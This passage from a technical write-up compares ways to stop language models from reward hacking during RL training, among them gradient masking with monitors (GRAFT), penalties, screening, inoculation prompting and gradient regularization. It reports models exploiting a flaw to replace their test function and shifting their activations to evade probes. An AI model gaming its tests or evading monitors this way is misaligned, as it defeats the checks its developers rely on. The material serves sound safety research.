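| One GPU against eight, BF16 | around $10^{-2}$, more where terms cancel |
| Movement of blocked weights | 0 |
| Forbidden share after projecting the update | below about $10^{-6}$ |

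The last value is nonzero because the master weights are also rounded. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $2\times10^{-9}$ apart, which is 0.2% of an update of $10^{-6}$.

### What to log during a run

The share of the weight change that lies in forbidden directions belongs in the log of the real run, because momentum and refreshed subspaces can increase that share later. Measures of the learning itself are also useful to log.

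The most important measurement is a true score on prompts without the loophole, plotted next to the training reward. For GRAFT, this means testing the model both with and without the forget adapter. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient norm rose when reward hacking began in an unregularized run. The norm before clipping is therefore a warning signal that takes little compute to log, although it would not detect a hack that earns its reward reliably.

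A monitor's flag rate can reveal problems, but it can fall either because the model cheats less or because the monitor catches less of the cheating. Reading a random sample of unflagged responses distinguishes the two. If 3% of unflagged responses contain a cheat, a sample of 100 will include at least one about 95% of the time.

### Controls that isolate the intervention

An intervention usually comes with other changes, such as new adapters, extra data or a different learning rate, so a comparison with ordinary GRPO measures the combined effect of the intervention and those changes.

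Training GRAFT's two adapters without routing and then removing one cut cheating to about 22% of responses, so much of the improvement over ordinary GRPO did not require a monitor. Adding routing cut it further, to 1.6%, and Ward and colleagues used the same learning rate for both versions. A model they trained on the anchor prompts alone did not learn to cheat, but its arithmetic improved only slightly, so the anchors do not account for GRAFT's gain in skill.

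A stricter control for routing would shuffle the flags among the responses. The trainer would then mask the same number of responses, but the flags would carry no information about cheating.

For a projection, the matching control is a random subspace of equal rank:

```python
U, _ = torch.linalg.qr(torch.randn(outputs, K))
```

Testing several random subspaces is better than testing one. The developer should also compare the total length of the weight change between the random and chosen versions, because a random subspace may capture much less of the gradient. If the random version prevents hacking equally well with a weight change of the same length, the choice of directions did not matter.

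Training with a smaller learning rate tests whether the intervention merely slows training. This control is very important for TDGA, which confines updates to directions from a clean supervised run. Its rank-1 version delayed hacking from about 50 steps to at least 400. If the time to hacking were inversely proportional to the learning rate, dividing the rate by eight would also delay hacking to about step 400. Plotting true reward against training reward, instead of against steps, would make such a slowdown easier to recognize.

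Tuning effort should be equal too. Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, reward penalties and preventative steering, but for inoculation prompting they reused the rate from the run without intervention. They also ran GRAFT with more seeds. These differences leave some doubt about the size of GRAFT's lead over inoculation prompting, though not about the effect of routing.

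Tuning must also rely on what a developer could observe. Ward and colleagues scored each run as its training reward minus twice its rate of detectable cheating. Among the alternatives to GRAFT, the highest-scoring run used a reward penalty and had a true cheating rate of 28% of responses. Choosing settings by the true cheating rate would have avoided that run, but a developer would not know that rate.

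### A benchmark of simpler remedies

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda compared several such remedies in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026). In their main task, Qwen3-4B solves programming problems but can exploit a flaw to replace the function that tests its answer. The model almost never did this before RL. Without intervention, it discovered the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps of GRPO and eventually exploited it in 79% of test responses.

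Two of the remedies use a monitor. A penalty subtracts the full reward for correctness from each flagged response. Screening removes flagged responses from the update and from the calculation of the advantages, so it is a gradient mask on whole responses. Inoculation prompting, which encourages the model to exploit the flaw during training only, needs no monitor. The first coding experiments ran for 200 steps with three seeds per method:

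| Remedy | Monitor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | perfect | about 0% hacking |
| Screening | perfect | 0.9% hacking |
| Penalty | 90% accurate, random errors | 15% hacking on average, from one run in three |
| Penalty | probe, 80% accurate during training | 0% hacking |
| Screening | probe | hacking took over in one run of three |
| Penalty | language model judge, about 50% accurate | some protection, but less learning |
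| Screening | language model judge | hacking took over in two runs of three |
| Inoculation prompting | none | partial protection that varied widely between runs |

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. With a perfect monitor, both penalties and screening produced models that coded better than those trained without the flaw. At equal monitor accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 points more coding performance than penalties but let hacking take hold more often.

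Screening failed in one run because the monitor came to flag more than half of the responses, many of them harmless. This left few responses in each update, so the hacks the monitor missed dominated it. GRAFT's retain adapter also learns only from unflagged responses, so it could face the same problem with a monitor that flags too much.

The failed penalty run comes down to arithmetic. Working code earned 0.5 and passing the tests another 3. A 90% accurate monitor reduced nine hacks in ten from 3.5 to 0.5, which left an average of

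$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8 .$$

That average is higher than the 0.5 reward for an honest failure, so GRPO still reinforced hacking on problems the model could not solve. A penalty of 4 would have reduced the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished falsely flagged answers more severely.

### Ten seeds instead of three

Three seeds give little evidence about a failure that happens in only some runs. If hacking takes over in 30% of runs, there is a 34% chance that three runs will all avoid it, but only a 3% chance that ten will. The follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026), used ten seeds and extended the coding runs to 400 steps. It kept a medical task from the first paper, in which the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and added a task in which the model could earn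 reward by inventing biographical facts.

Simple penalties did much worse. With either a probe or a language model judge, hacking took over in most coding runs. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because the model can learn to exploit a real monitor's consistent mistakes but not random ones. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how it will perform during training.

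The two rounds gave different results for probes partly because the successful early probe was trained on examples of this particular hack, while the later one was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on responses from three unmonitored runs, it also suppressed hacking. In repeats of those three runs, it kept working without any sign of evasion. With new seeds, it still suppressed hacking, but the model's activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores, which a developer would not have noticed from the hacking rate alone.

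Stronger intervention had a similar drawback. Monitors that influenced the reward more suppressed hacking better, but the model evaded them more often.

Easier training problems also reduced hacking, with or without a monitor, and the same arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a 90% accurate monitor wrongly penalizes one honest attempt in ten, and the model solves a share $s$ of the problems. The average reward for an honest attempt is then $0.5+3s-0.3$. This exceeds the 0.8 for hacking only if $s$ is above 20%, which is about the share of training problems the untrained model solved.

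### When a simpler remedy is enough

Penalties are a reasonable first choice if the monitor's errors look random and a check of unflagged responses finds few cheats. They become risky when the monitor consistently misses one kind of cheat, which is the case GRAFT was built for. But Ward and colleagues used simple rules as monitors in their RL experiments, and nobody has shown that GRAFT works with the probes and judges that failed in the follow-up benchmark. Running GRAFT on that benchmark would be a natural next test.

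The choice of training prompts can matter as much as the method. Ward and colleagues repeated their arithmetic experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model with cheating possible on only half of the prompts. In the other half, they told the model that its changes to the test file would be ignored and that only its arithmetic expression counted. The model could therefore keep practising arithmetic on those prompts even if it cheated on all the others.

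All the methods then reached about the same skill on the version of the task without a loophole. Inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both skill and cheating even though its learning rate was not tuned, and it only adds a sentence to the prompt. A developer who can close the loophole on part of the training data should try inoculation prompting first.

Some simple remedies still fail when safe prompts are mixed in. In Ward and colleagues' six toy tasks, cheating also earned nothing on half of the prompts, yet penalties still led to undetected cheating. Inoculation prompting gave only partial protection in the Wong benchmark, where every training prompt had the flaw.

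Another candidate is an auxiliary loss that fits into a single backward pass. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty only to the model's predictions on the prompt tokens, so the model can change its responses while its representation of the task stays close to the original. On three tasks, this kept the hacking rate below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training. The method needs a reference model but no monitor, which makes it a useful baseline for more elaborate gradient changes.

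Remedies can also be combined. Ward and colleagues suggest using some monitors for penalties and others for routing. A monitor that is hard to fool could supply the penalty, and one with known blind spots could set the mask.

### Does gradient regularization prevent hacking or delay it?

Two groups reached different conclusions about gradient regularization, which steers training toward regions where the reward changes gently. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, it prevented the collapse that occurred when a model learned to fool a weak judge. When Deng and colleagues used it as a baseline for TDGA, it only postponed the collapse:

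| True reward | Highest | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

| | Ackermann and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hacking | flaws in a judge or reward model, easy formatting points | a loophole in the prompt |
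| Model | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |
| KL penalty | none with regularization | 0.001 |
| Strength $\gamma$ | 0.001 in mathematics, tuned for AlpacaFarm | not reported |

The most interesting difference is the type of loophole. Ackermann and colleagues describe a hacked reward as a sharp peak, which fits a judge that excess brackets can confuse. But a loophole in the prompt may work every time, whatever words the model uses. The reward for using it would then be flat, so gradient regularization would not steer the model away from it. Ackermann and colleagues warn about this kind of flat but incorrect optimum.

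Tuning is at least as likely an explanation. Deng and colleagues trained at twice the learning rate and do not report trying several values of $\gamma$, so their regularization may have been too weak. For stability, Ackermann and colleagues shifted only the transformer blocks and clipped the two gradients separately. Deng and colleagues do not say whether they did either. A coding error in the baseline is also possible, but sharpness-aware minimization, a closely related method, failed in the same way.

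The groups also measured success at different times. On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues stopped each run early according to its training win rate, which can make a method that delays collapse look like one that prevents it. Early stopping does not explain their results with the judge on GSM8K, where only the unregularized model's accuracy collapsed during training.

One could try to distinguish between the explanations by running Ackermann and colleagues' published code on Deng and colleagues' task with several values of $\gamma$ and both learning rates. If the gradient norm rises as the true reward falls, the regularization was probably too weak. If the norm stays low while the true reward collapses, the model has found a flat but wrong optimum, and a larger $\gamma$ would not help.
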